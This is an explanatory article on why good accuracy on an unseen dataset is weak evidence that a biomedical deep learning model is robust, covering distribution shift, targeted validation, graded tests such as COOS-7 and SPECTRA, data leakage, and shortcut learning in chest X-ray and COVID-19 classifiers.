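# Why accuracy on unseen datasets is weak evidence that a biomedical deep learning model is robust

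## What an unseen dataset can show about a medical model

Deep learning models read chest X-rays, grade tissue slides and estimate from hospital records which patients are likely to deteriorate. A computer fits each model's parameters to past cases, and the model is then used on patients, machines and hospitals that those cases did not include. Developers who call such a model robust usually cite its accuracy on a dataset not used in its training. This test is useful, but narrower than the word "robust" suggests. A good result shows that the model worked on that dataset, but doesn't establish whether it will work at the next hospital, on the next scanner or in a year's time.

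### Training, testing and the usual measures

Developers of a model that detects edema (fluid in the lungs) on chest X-rays start with a collection of films already labeled "edema" or "no edema". During training, the computer adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs move closer to the labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually divide such a collection into a training set, a "validation set" for monitoring progress during training, and a test set that they use only after training. Measuring accuracy on the test set is an internal test, because its films come from the same source as the training films.

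An external validation tests the finished model on data from a source that was not used to build it, such as another hospital's films. (This is unrelated to the "validation set", which is used during training.) A random split of one hospital's films gives only an internal test. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call "independent" a misnomer for the two parts of such a split, even when no patient appears in both.

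The model gives each film a score, and the hospital picks an operating threshold above which a film counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased films that the model flags, so a model that flags 80 of 100 films with edema has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy films that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random diseased film scores above a random healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. It does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the films to which it assigns a 20% probability of edema do show edema, and likewise for other probabilities.

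At a new hospital, a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a standard image network on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and reached an internal AUROC of 0.847 across 14 findings. They then tested it on films from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, using only the findings that each dataset's labels shared with NIH's. The AUROC fell only slightly at Stanford, from 0.857 to 0.824, and rose in Hanoi, from 0.829 to 0.893. But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, the model's sensitivity for edema dropped from 0.424 to 0.008 at Stanford, where it detected only one of the 121 films that showed edema. It still ranked the films well, with an AUROC for edema above 0.82, but nearly all the scores had fallen below the threshold.

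### Distribution shift and its kinds

The distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each combination of film $X$ and label $Y$ occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is later used on. What to do about it depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

A new scanner changes the images but not the patients. Castro and colleagues write $Z$ for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treat the image $X$ as an imperfect measurement of it. An acquisition shift is then a change in $P(X \mid Z)$, the distribution of images for a given anatomy. One of their examples is a brain-tumour model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans and then used on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. In pathology, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues note in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021)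 that hospitals with different equipment produce differently stained cell images. The patients may also differ, for instance in age, and then the distribution of $Z$ changes too. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups scanners, protocols and populations as causes of covariate shift, in which $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of disease given the image, stays the same.

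Disease frequency, $P(Y)$, can also change on its own. If diseased and healthy films each look the same as before, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but the share of flags that are correct changes. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 films of which 200 show disease, it flags 160 diseased films and 80 healthy ones, so two in three flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 films show disease, it flags 16 diseased films and 98 healthy ones, so about one in seven flags is correct.

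Recalibrating the model's outputs often fixes this if nothing else has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that methods that correct for a new scanner fail when disease frequency has changed. The two shifts can also affect a model's outputs similarly, so the outputs alone may not show which correction to use.

A change in the link between findings and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, is harder to deal with. Two hospitals may label the same film differently because they use different grading scales, or because one relies on senior radiologists and the other on trainees. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and see no clear solution short of relabelling. They describe a related difficulty, manifestation shift, in which the disease itself takes a different form in the body. Annotation probably explains part of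 the higher AUROC in Hanoi. The NIH labels came from automatic mining of radiology reports and the Hanoi labels from the consensus of five radiologists, and Chapagai and colleagues consider the higher AUROC consistent with the cleaner labels.

Clinical practice also shifts, which matters most for models that use patient records. Doctors order a blood test when they suspect something, so the order itself predicts disease. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) use this example to show that a model trained on test orders may fail when the hospital changes its testing policy, even if the patients stay the same. Such changes can be abrupt. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* cites the new diagnosis codes of the COVID-19 pandemic, after which prediction models trained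 on the older codes performed worse. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, adds slower causes of shift, such as rising life expectancy.

Real external datasets usually mix several of these. At NIH, 38% of the test films were taken with the beam passing from front to back, the usual arrangement for patients too ill to stand; at Stanford, where the records give the view, the figure was 84%. The Stanford patients were also older and had labels from a different process. A single AUROC from Stanford measures the net effect of all this at once. Several datasets help less than one might hope, as Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, argue: if nobody can fully say how the datasets differ, or if they do not differ enough, they support only limited conclusions about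 the hospital where the model will work. (Controlled-shift tests, which change one known property at a time, get around part of this problem.)

### One distribution or a set of them

The gap between external validation and robustness is easiest to see in symbols. Let $\ell(f(X),Y)$ be the loss, a number for how wrong model $f$ is on one case. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the external data come from a distribution $Q$, the study estimates the expected loss under $Q$:

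$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, $R_Q(f)$ is the error rate at that hospital. A larger sample from the same hospital, even one of 100,000 films, reduces the uncertainty about $R_Q(f)$ but not about the model's error rate on any other distribution.

Robustness concerns a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions. Thams and colleagues measure it by the worst expected loss over the set:

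$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_P(f)$$

If $Q$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, then $R_Q(f)$ cannot exceed the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{P}$. External validation therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss but no upper bound. If the loss on $Q$ is unacceptable, then, sampling error aside, the model is not robust over $\mathcal{P}$, whatever further tests show. An acceptable loss on $Q$ does not rule out a very high loss on another distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. The same reasoning applies to AUROC, although it is not an average of per-case losses. Because a higher AUROC is better, the value at one hospital is at best an upper bound on the lowest value across all hospitals.

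Everything then hangs on what goes into $\mathcal{P}$. Without some restriction the worst case is absurd. In the testing-policy example it is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Even a sensible set may contain rare hospitals that dominate the result. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise. They imagine drawing hospitals at random from a population of candidates and look for the smallest loss $t$ that the model stays within at a fraction $\alpha$ of them:

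$$\Pr_{e}\{R_e(f) \le t\} \ge \alpha$$

Here $e$ is a randomly drawn hospital. $\alpha = 0.5$ describes the typical hospital, $\alpha = 0.95$ allows the model to do worse at one hospital in twenty, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst case. In terms of accuracy, this is a low quantile across hospitals.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue from philosophy of science that calling a model "robust" is incomplete until one says what stays stable, under changes to what, over what range of changes and within what tolerance. For example, "AUROC of at least 0.80 on adult frontal chest films from any scanner in this hospital group" is specific enough to refute. "Robust on external data" leaves out most of these details and is too vague to be much of a claim. Readers cannot safely fill in the details because "robust" is used in many senses. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025),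 in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found eight concepts of robustness across 274 publications. Only one concerned performance on external data and shifted populations, while others included robustness to missing data, wrong labels and deliberate attack.

### Two cues and four hospitals

An invented example shows how a sound external validation can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Suppose half of all X-ray films show the disease, and each film contains two cues. One is a true sign of disease, which gives the right answer 80% of the time at every hospital. The other is a small marker printed by one X-ray machine. The home hospital uses that machine for its sickest patients, so the marker agrees with the label in 90% of films. Hospital B assigns patients in nearly the same way, and the agreement there is 85%. Hospital C sends patients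 to whichever machine is free, so the agreement is 50%. Hospital D uses the marked machine for routine check-ups, so the marker usually indicates a healthy patient and agrees with the label in only 10% of films.

| Hospital | Accuracy, sign-only model | Accuracy, marker-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Home (internal test) | 80% | 90% |
| B (external validation) | 80% | 85% |
| C | 80% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 10% |

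A team that compares the two models at home will prefer the marker. If it is careful and validates both at B, it will prefer the marker again, and can report an external accuracy of 85% with a fall of only five points. There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic or with the independence of B's patients. B simply shares the habit that makes the marker informative. At C the chosen model is guessing, and at D it would do better if the hospital reversed its answers. (Switching to AUROC changes nothing, because for a yes-or-no cue that is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients the AUROC equals the accuracy.)

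Giving a single model both cues does not help either. If the cues err independently, and the marker on a film points to disease but the sign does not, the odds of disease at home are $(0.9/0.1) \times (0.2/0.8) = 2.25$ to 1, so the most accurate decision is to follow the marker. The same holds for every other disagreement. A model trained to be as accurate as possible at home will therefore give the same answers as the marker-only model on every film, and will also fail at C and D. Wiles and colleagues use the term spurious correlation for this pattern, in which two attributes go together in the training data but not in the test data. They suggest that for a mammogram, the irrelevant attribute could be the identity of the hospital.

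If the two cues had worked equally well on data from the training source, the outcome would have been partly luck. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) reviews evidence that many different networks can perform equally well on such data and then perform differently in practice, and that details as trivial as the random starting values determine which network the developers get.

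Over these four hospitals, the marker-only model is worse, with a worst error rate of 90% against 20% for the sign. If 96 of every 100 hospitals in the stated set resembled B, the marker-only model would have the lower error at $\alpha = 0.95$, 15% against 20%, but a much higher error at $\alpha = 0.99$. The marker mostly repeats what the staff already suspected when they chose the machine. This weakens the case for using it even at the home hospital, where a developer could argue that it adds ten points of accuracy. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) raises the same worry about patient records, where clinicians' actions carry much of the predictive information and a high overall score may not reflect what the model can do before anyone has acted.

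### Why external validation became the standard

Researchers use external validation because the alternatives overestimate a model's performance. The crudest alternative is to score a model on its own training cases. Collins and colleagues illustrate this with data from a trauma trial, which they used to build models that predicted death from four real predictors and ten columns of noise. With small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, when the true value was about 0.815. An internal test removes most of that overestimate, but its cases all come from one source, so it cannot show the effect of differences in patients, care or outcome definitions between hospitals.

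Some of the most useful results from external tests have been failures. The developer of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Wong and colleagues then measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. Collins and colleagues report a similar failure in the Framingham score, a long-established tool for predicting heart disease risk, which overestimated risk in men of every age when researchers checked it on British patients. Researchers needed only new patients with known outcomes to find these problems, not a theory of what had gone wrong. That is a large practical advantage over methods that need a list of possible shifts in advance.

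Success on an unseen dataset is weaker evidence than failure because, according to Collins and colleagues, a model can never be proven "always valid". They accept that each further good result makes success in an untested setting more likely, but it does not guarantee it. They also suspect that the published record is too favourable, since developers have little reason to publish poor results and journals have little interest in validation studies. Yet some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. Collins and colleagues consider that rule outdated because it pushes researchers to use whatever second dataset is easiest to obtain, even if it is small or unrepresentative.

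## Choosing a held-out test that contains the change of interest

A dataset can be new to a model without containing the change the model will face in use. Suppose a group of hospitals wants to run an edema model on films from portable X-ray machines it will buy next year. A public dataset from another continent would provide external validation, but if all its films come from fixed machines, good accuracy on them is almost no evidence of good accuracy on portable films. The hospitals would learn more from 300 portable films taken at a nearby hospital. To know they need those films, they must first list the changes the model has to withstand.

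### Writing down the changes first

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, recommend choosing validation data that match the patients and setting the model is intended for. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and validated it at others in the city, which is the right test for use in Manchester but has limited value for use in London. A later validation in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for British hospitals, although it would be very useful to a hospital in Sydney. Sperrin and colleagues object to calling any model "validated" without saying for whom, and they call the difference between the tested and the intended setting the validation gap. They accept a careful internal test as sufficient if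 the development data are plentiful and represent the intended patients.

Many researchers skip this step. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population of intended use. In one case from that review, researchers applied a model from specialist centres to general hospitals, where patients were older and the predicted outcome was rarer, and it severely overestimated the risk. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to report an external validation. Only 55.6% specified the kind of transfer they tested, 25.6% were vague about it, and the rest only discussed external validation as future work.

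Alpers and Westphal want researchers to define the target as constraints on the test patients, on the training data and on the relation between them, for example "the test patient comes from a country that is absent from the training data". These constraints then determine the data split. They demonstrate this on a stroke trial of 19,435 patients in 36 countries, using data from the five countries with the most patients to train models that predict death within 14 days. With 5,000 training patients, the expected AUROC was 0.782 for new patients from the same countries (95% interval 0.730 to 0.833) and 0.772 for patients from a new country (0.665 to 0.881). The expected AUROCs hardly differ, but the interval for a new country is about twice as wide. Differences would probably be larger in routine care, because the hospitals in this trial all followed one protocol.

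Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for biomedical foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to many tasks, in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. They examined over 50 such models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was consistent performance on several datasets, which they consider a convenient proxy for robustness but no guarantee of it. Developers tested only 9.8% of the models on data from external sites.

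Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the changes that users are likely to meet and the measure of performance that the model must maintain under them. Their specification for a model that drafts MRI reports includes scanners from the four largest vendors, variation in contrast, cropping and resolution, common imaging artefacts, and images that aren't MRI scans at all. The model is allowed to refuse some of these inputs. Developers can turn each item into a few quantitative tests. Xian and colleagues prefer this to searching for harmful alterations within a fixed mathematical distance of an image, because such alterations may not resemble what happens in a clinic. The MRI example doesn't include numbers, so a developer would still have to specify how large a fall in performance counts as failure, which is the tolerance that Freiesleben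 and Grote ask for.

### What each held-out test changes

Once the team has written the list, it can look for data in which those changes occur. Checking the list against the column for what stays the same shows which changes a test leaves out, and passing that test is no evidence that the model can handle them.

| Held-out test | What changes | What stays the same | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
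| Random image split | The individual images | Source, period and equipment; often the patients too | The model has done more than memorise its training images |
| Patient-level split | The patients | Source, period, equipment and labelling | It works on new patients of the same kind |
| Later period, same hospital | Whatever changed in between: patient mix, practice, software | The site, and usually most of the equipment | It survived the changes of that period |
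| Held-out hospital | Patients, equipment, staff and habits, all at once | Often national guidelines, scanner vendors and some shortcuts | It works at that hospital |
| New country | As above, plus population and health system | Often the type of scan and the definition of disease | It works at the hospitals sampled there |
| Same specimens re-scanned | The scanner | Tissue, patients and diagnosis | It tolerates those scanners |
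| Cue-balanced set | The link between one named cue and the label | Ideally everything else | It does not depend on that cue |
| Prospective local data | The patients, who arrive after the model is finished | The hospital of use and its current workflow | It works there at present |

Splitting a dataset randomly by image can overstate a model's accuracy even on new patients. If a patient has five films, some will probably land in the training set and others in the test set, and the model can score well by recognising the patient's ribs or pacemaker. Keeping all of a patient's films in the same set prevents this.

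A team with data from several hospitals might hold one of them out. Collins and colleagues think this wastes data during development and recommend internal-external cross-validation instead. The team trains a model on all but one hospital, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every hospital. The final model uses all the data. ISARIC 4C, which predicts deterioration in adults with COVID-19, was developed and tested this way on 74,944 patients from nine UK regions, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence of how the model would perform in a new UK region in the same phase of the pandemic. Repeated training may take too much computation for a large network, and Collins and colleagues then accept holding out one or more centres. They are more critical of splitting by time during development, because the team must either train or test on outdated data.

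The test also needs enough patients with the disease. In *Validation in prediction research* (2018), Steyerberg simulated validations of models whose true AUROC was known. With three diseased patients among ten, a model with a true AUROC of 0.7 scored 1.0 in 6% of the simulations. With 100 diseased patients, a model with a true AUROC of 0.8 usually scored between 0.75 and 0.85, and with 500, between 0.78 and 0.82. Steyerberg recommends at least 100 diseased patients. If a fifth of the 300 portable films show edema, the hospital group has only 60 and should collect more.

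### Reproducibility and transportability

In *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, Justice, Covinsky and Berlin (1999) distinguish reproducibility (accuracy in new patients from the same population) from transportability (accuracy in patients from a different but plausibly related population). They observe that a prediction system often works only in one historical period, one place, one spectrum of disease, one follow-up interval or with one method of data collection. Success across one of these changes doesn't carry over to the others, so a model that works in another city may still fail ten years later.

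An external validation may test only reproducibility if the outside patients resemble the development patients. To check for this, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose pooling the two groups and fitting a second model, the membership model, to predict which group each patient came from. Its inputs are the original model's predictors and the outcome. If its AUROC is near 0.5, it can't distinguish the two groups, and the external validation hardly tested how the original model performs on a different population.

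Debray and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test.

| Sample | Setting | Patients | With thrombosis | Membership AUROC | AUROC of the thrombosis model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| Validation 1 | Primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
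| Validation 2 | Primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3 | Secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

They conclude that validation 1 mainly tested reproducibility, whereas the other two tested transportability. The thrombosis model scored higher on the less similar samples because their patients varied more in predicted risk, which makes them easier to rank. A reader who saw only the last column might think the model itself worked better on patients less like those it was developed on.

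A membership AUROC near 0.5 can still conceal a change that matters. For a single yes-or-no feature that is present in a share $p$ of one sample and $q$ of the other, the membership AUROC is

$$0.5 + \frac{|p-q|}{2}$$

so the fall in thrombosis from 22% to 16% would by itself give only 0.53. Yet the thrombosis model's predicted risks were systematically too high in validation 1, and Debray and colleagues suggest correcting them before use there.

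The invented hospitals from the marker example show that the check needs access to the agreement between marker and label. The two agree on 90% of films at home, 85% at B, 50% at C and 10% at D. A membership model that can use this agreement would score 0.525 for B, 0.70 for C and 0.90 for D, and the low score for B would correctly indicate that B is an uninformative place to test. The marker and the disease each appear on half the films at every hospital, so a membership model that considers them only separately would score 0.5 everywhere and miss even the reversal at D.

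Debray and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends strongly on the variables included and that the membership model can overfit. Scoring the membership model on patients held out from its training is safer. The check works best with patient-level development data, which outside researchers often can't get.

With images, the difficulty is usually the opposite, because a network finds differences between almost any two hospitals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of ten pathology foundation models found that the hospital of origin could be predicted from a model's internal representation of a slide image with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model. A membership score near 1 therefore shows only that something differs, perhaps just the stain, and not that the difference is on the team's list. That evaluation, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to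 Medical Center Differences* (2025), instead tests whether images that a model represents as similar share a cancer type or only a hospital. Cancer type had more influence than hospital in only one model. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a benchmark, PathoROB, that extends this comparison to 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

### Graded tests from biology

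Biologists can repeat an experiment, changing more of its conditions each time, which is rarely possible with patients. *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (Lu, Schormann and colleagues, 2019) describes COOS-7, a dataset of 132,209 images of mouse cells in which a fluorescent protein lit up one of seven parts of the cell. A classifier has to identify that part. The cells grew in small wells on plates, and the images are divided into a training set of 41,456 and four test sets. The table gives error rates, averaged over the seven classes, for a deep network and for a simpler classifier that compares hand-designed measures of texture.

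| Test set | Difference from training | Images | Error, deep network | Error, texture classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random images from the same plates | 10,364 | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Same plates, different wells | 17,021 | 1.5% | 11.2% |
| 3 | New plates on different days, mostly months apart | 32,596 | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| 4 | New plate, different day and microscope | 30,772 | 5.4% | 25.6% |

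The network's error barely changed on new wells but rose about fivefold on new plates. Every classifier that Lu and colleagues tried did worse on sets 3 and 4 than on the first two. Although set 4 adds a new microscope to the new day, the network's error was lower on it than on set 3, while the texture classifier's was much higher. Set 4 has only one plate per class, so its results may partly reflect quirks of individual plates.

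The overall error also doesn't show which classes are misclassified. On set 4, versions of the network with different final classifiers still recognised six of the seven classes with a sensitivity above 0.97, but sensitivity for early endosomes, small compartments that sort material entering the cell, fell from 0.989 to 0.684. Classifiers mostly misclassified them as one structure on set 3 and as another on set 4. Lu and colleagues conclude that one unseen dataset may not be enough to call a classifier robust, because the next can cause errors that the first did not.

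Molecular data allow a finer gradation, because a computer can measure how similar two sequences are. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called SPECTRA. The researcher first defines when two samples count as similar. For different proteins this might be more than 30% identity when aligned, and for variants of one gene it might be a single shared mutation. The program then picks a sample at random, keeps it, and deletes each sample similar to it with probability $s$. It repeats this until every sample has been kept or deleted, then uses 80% of the kept samples for training and 20% for testing. At $s=0$ it deletes nothing and the split is random, while at $s=1$ no test sample is similar to any training sample. Ektefaie and colleagues raise $s$ in steps of 0.05, with three splits at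 each step, and train a new model on every split. They then plot performance against $s$ and report the area under the curve.

They applied SPECTRA to 18 datasets and 19 models, and performance generally fell as similarity did. The AUROC of a simple statistical model that predicts whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin fell from above 0.9 to 0.5. For ESM2, a large protein model further trained to predict the brightness of a fluorescent jellyfish protein, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values fell from above 0.9 to below 0.4. The fall was less steep for ESM2 and a smaller network on rifampicin resistance, where both kept an AUROC above 0.7 even at $s=1$.

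Each existing benchmark corresponds to a single point on these curves, often a lenient one. In a benchmark that separates proteins by family, 97% of the test samples still resembled something in the training set. In another, which separates older from newer records of how drugs bind to proteins, 76% did, so newer records were not necessarily different from the training data. The rifampicin result also matches experience with commercial resistance tests, which relied on a few common mutations and later misclassified many patients in regions where other mutations circulate.

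The area under the curve can hide poor worst-case performance. The simple rifampicin model had an area of 0.86 even though its performance fell to chance by the end of the curve, so reports should include the whole curve. Removing similar samples also shrinks the dataset, and part of the drop in performance may come from having less training data. Because SPECTRA trains a new model for every split, it evaluates a method of building models rather than the finished model a hospital would buy. This training took between an hour and five days per curve, depending on the model.

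### Changes that nobody listed

SPECTRA measures only the kind of similarity that the researcher defined. The smaller network's AUROC for rifampicin varied widely between splits with the same $s$, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Ektefaie and colleagues traced much of this variation to splits whose training and test mutations covered different stretches of the gene's critical region, where the network did badly. The original definition of similarity ignored this difference. They recommend treating such variation as a sign that an important property is missing from the test.

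Even a careful written specification has the same weakness. Xian and colleagues concede that tracing every route from a change in the data to a failure takes too much work, and that several changes can act at once. They suggest linking the specification to incident reports and adding failures in use as new items. Sperrin and colleagues point out that a hospital always uses a model after the study that tested it, so a gap in time remains even when everything else matches.

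This is a reason to keep some test data that nobody chose to represent a particular change. If the hospital group can test at one more site than its list requires, it could pick that site at random from all those that will use the model. The test will then include whatever is unusual about that site, even if nobody thought to list it.

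## Checking that the unseen data do not share the training data's shortcuts

A test set can contain the right change and still mislead because it is not independent of the training data. It may include some of the same images or patients, which is common when people merge public collections and release them under a new name. A search for copies can uncover this overlap. But it cannot uncover the problem that arises when the patients are all new and an irrelevant cue still occurs with the disease as it did in the training data, like the marker at hospital B in the invented example.

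### The same images under another name

Researchers often train brain-tumour models on a public collection of about 7,000 MRI images, which its creator assembled from three older collections. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, set out to test such models on other datasets, including SARTAJ, but found that the collection contained 82.9% of SARTAJ. The collection's documentation lists SARTAJ as a source, yet some papers have used the two as separate datasets.

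The collection comes divided into fixed training and test sets, and 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical copy among the training images. Images from the same patient can also look very similar without being copies, because an MRI examination produces a stack of cross-sections and neighbouring cross-sections of a tumour look alike. Vangala and colleagues traced some of the test images to a source with patient identifiers, and 95.5% of these came from a patient who also appeared in the training set.

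Copies don't always raise the score much. When Vangala and colleagues removed them from the test set, the balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of nine kinds of network changed by only 0.009 on average. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, tested six networks on a collection built from the same three sources, where 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Accuracy was 94.5% to 95.6% on the full test set, but 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 test images that had no copy in the training set and came from no patient known to be in it. Removing the shared patients may explain this larger fall, although the 773 images may also just be harder.

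Even after copies are removed, a model can still score well by using a shortcut. Almost all the tumour-free images in this collection came from one source, so anything typical of that source predicts the absence of a tumour. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier on file properties alone, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, about as well as some of the networks that analysed the images. The networks never receive these file properties, so this result doesn't prove that they recognise the source, but it does mean that recognising the source would be enough for a very high score.

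Private hospital data can also overlap with public data. *Analysis of Chest X-ray for COVID-19 Diagnosis* reports that some films in a separately obtained set were already in COVIDx, a public collection, because one of the participating hospitals had donated its films earlier. Two external test sets can also overlap with each other. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) reports that 55 of the 60 images in one colonoscopy test set also appear in another. Neither set contained near-duplicates of the training images, so both were valid external tests, but good results on both are little more evidence than good results on one.

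### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) described an early case of a shared cue in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 films from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both, and kept each patient's films on the same side of the split. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

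| Training films | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (internal) | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 (internal) | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 (internal) | 0.805 (internal) | 0.931 (internal) | 0.815 |

The two single-hospital networks did clearly worse at each other's hospital than at their own. Their results in Indiana were inconclusive because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia, far fewer than the 100 diseased patients that Steyerberg recommends.

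The network in the bottom row has a pooled score of 0.931, but it was no better within either hospital than the networks trained there alone. Its higher pooled score must therefore come from ranking one hospital's films above the other's. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of NIH films, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia films in the two collections but only 20% of the other films. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and scored each film by its hospital's average pneumonia rate, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

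Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test films, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

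They then tested whether the link between hospital and disease caused the inflated score. They drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUROC (both hospitals) | External AUROC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
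| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did internally and the worse it did in Indiana. The intervals for Indiana are wide (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row), so the size of the external fall is uncertain. But the experiment was designed to vary only the link between hospital and disease, so this pattern is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Testing on new patients from the same two hospitals could not have revealed the shortcut, because the same link held for them.

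Shortcuts can also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white inverted. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

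### COVID-19 films from separate sources

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so the source perfectly predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned.

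Their Dataset I imitated the common practice. Its negative films were the 112,120 from NIH. Its 408 positive films, from 262 patients, came from a public repository that Joseph Cohen had compiled from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* reports that Cohen later added a note asking users not to claim diagnostic performance without a clinical study. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer case, with both groups from the region of Valencia in Spain. Its 1,596 positive films came from several hospitals, and its 96,270 negative films came from one hospital and a different period.

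The networks trained on Dataset I scored highly on held-out films from Dataset I but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. More surprisingly, networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out films from Dataset II and badly on Dataset I, so drawing both groups from one region had not removed the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also checked whether model complexity or labelling explained the drop. Simpler models generalised no better, and the gap remained when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

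To find the cues, they made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the image edges and the area around the diaphragm. They also trained a second kind of network to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

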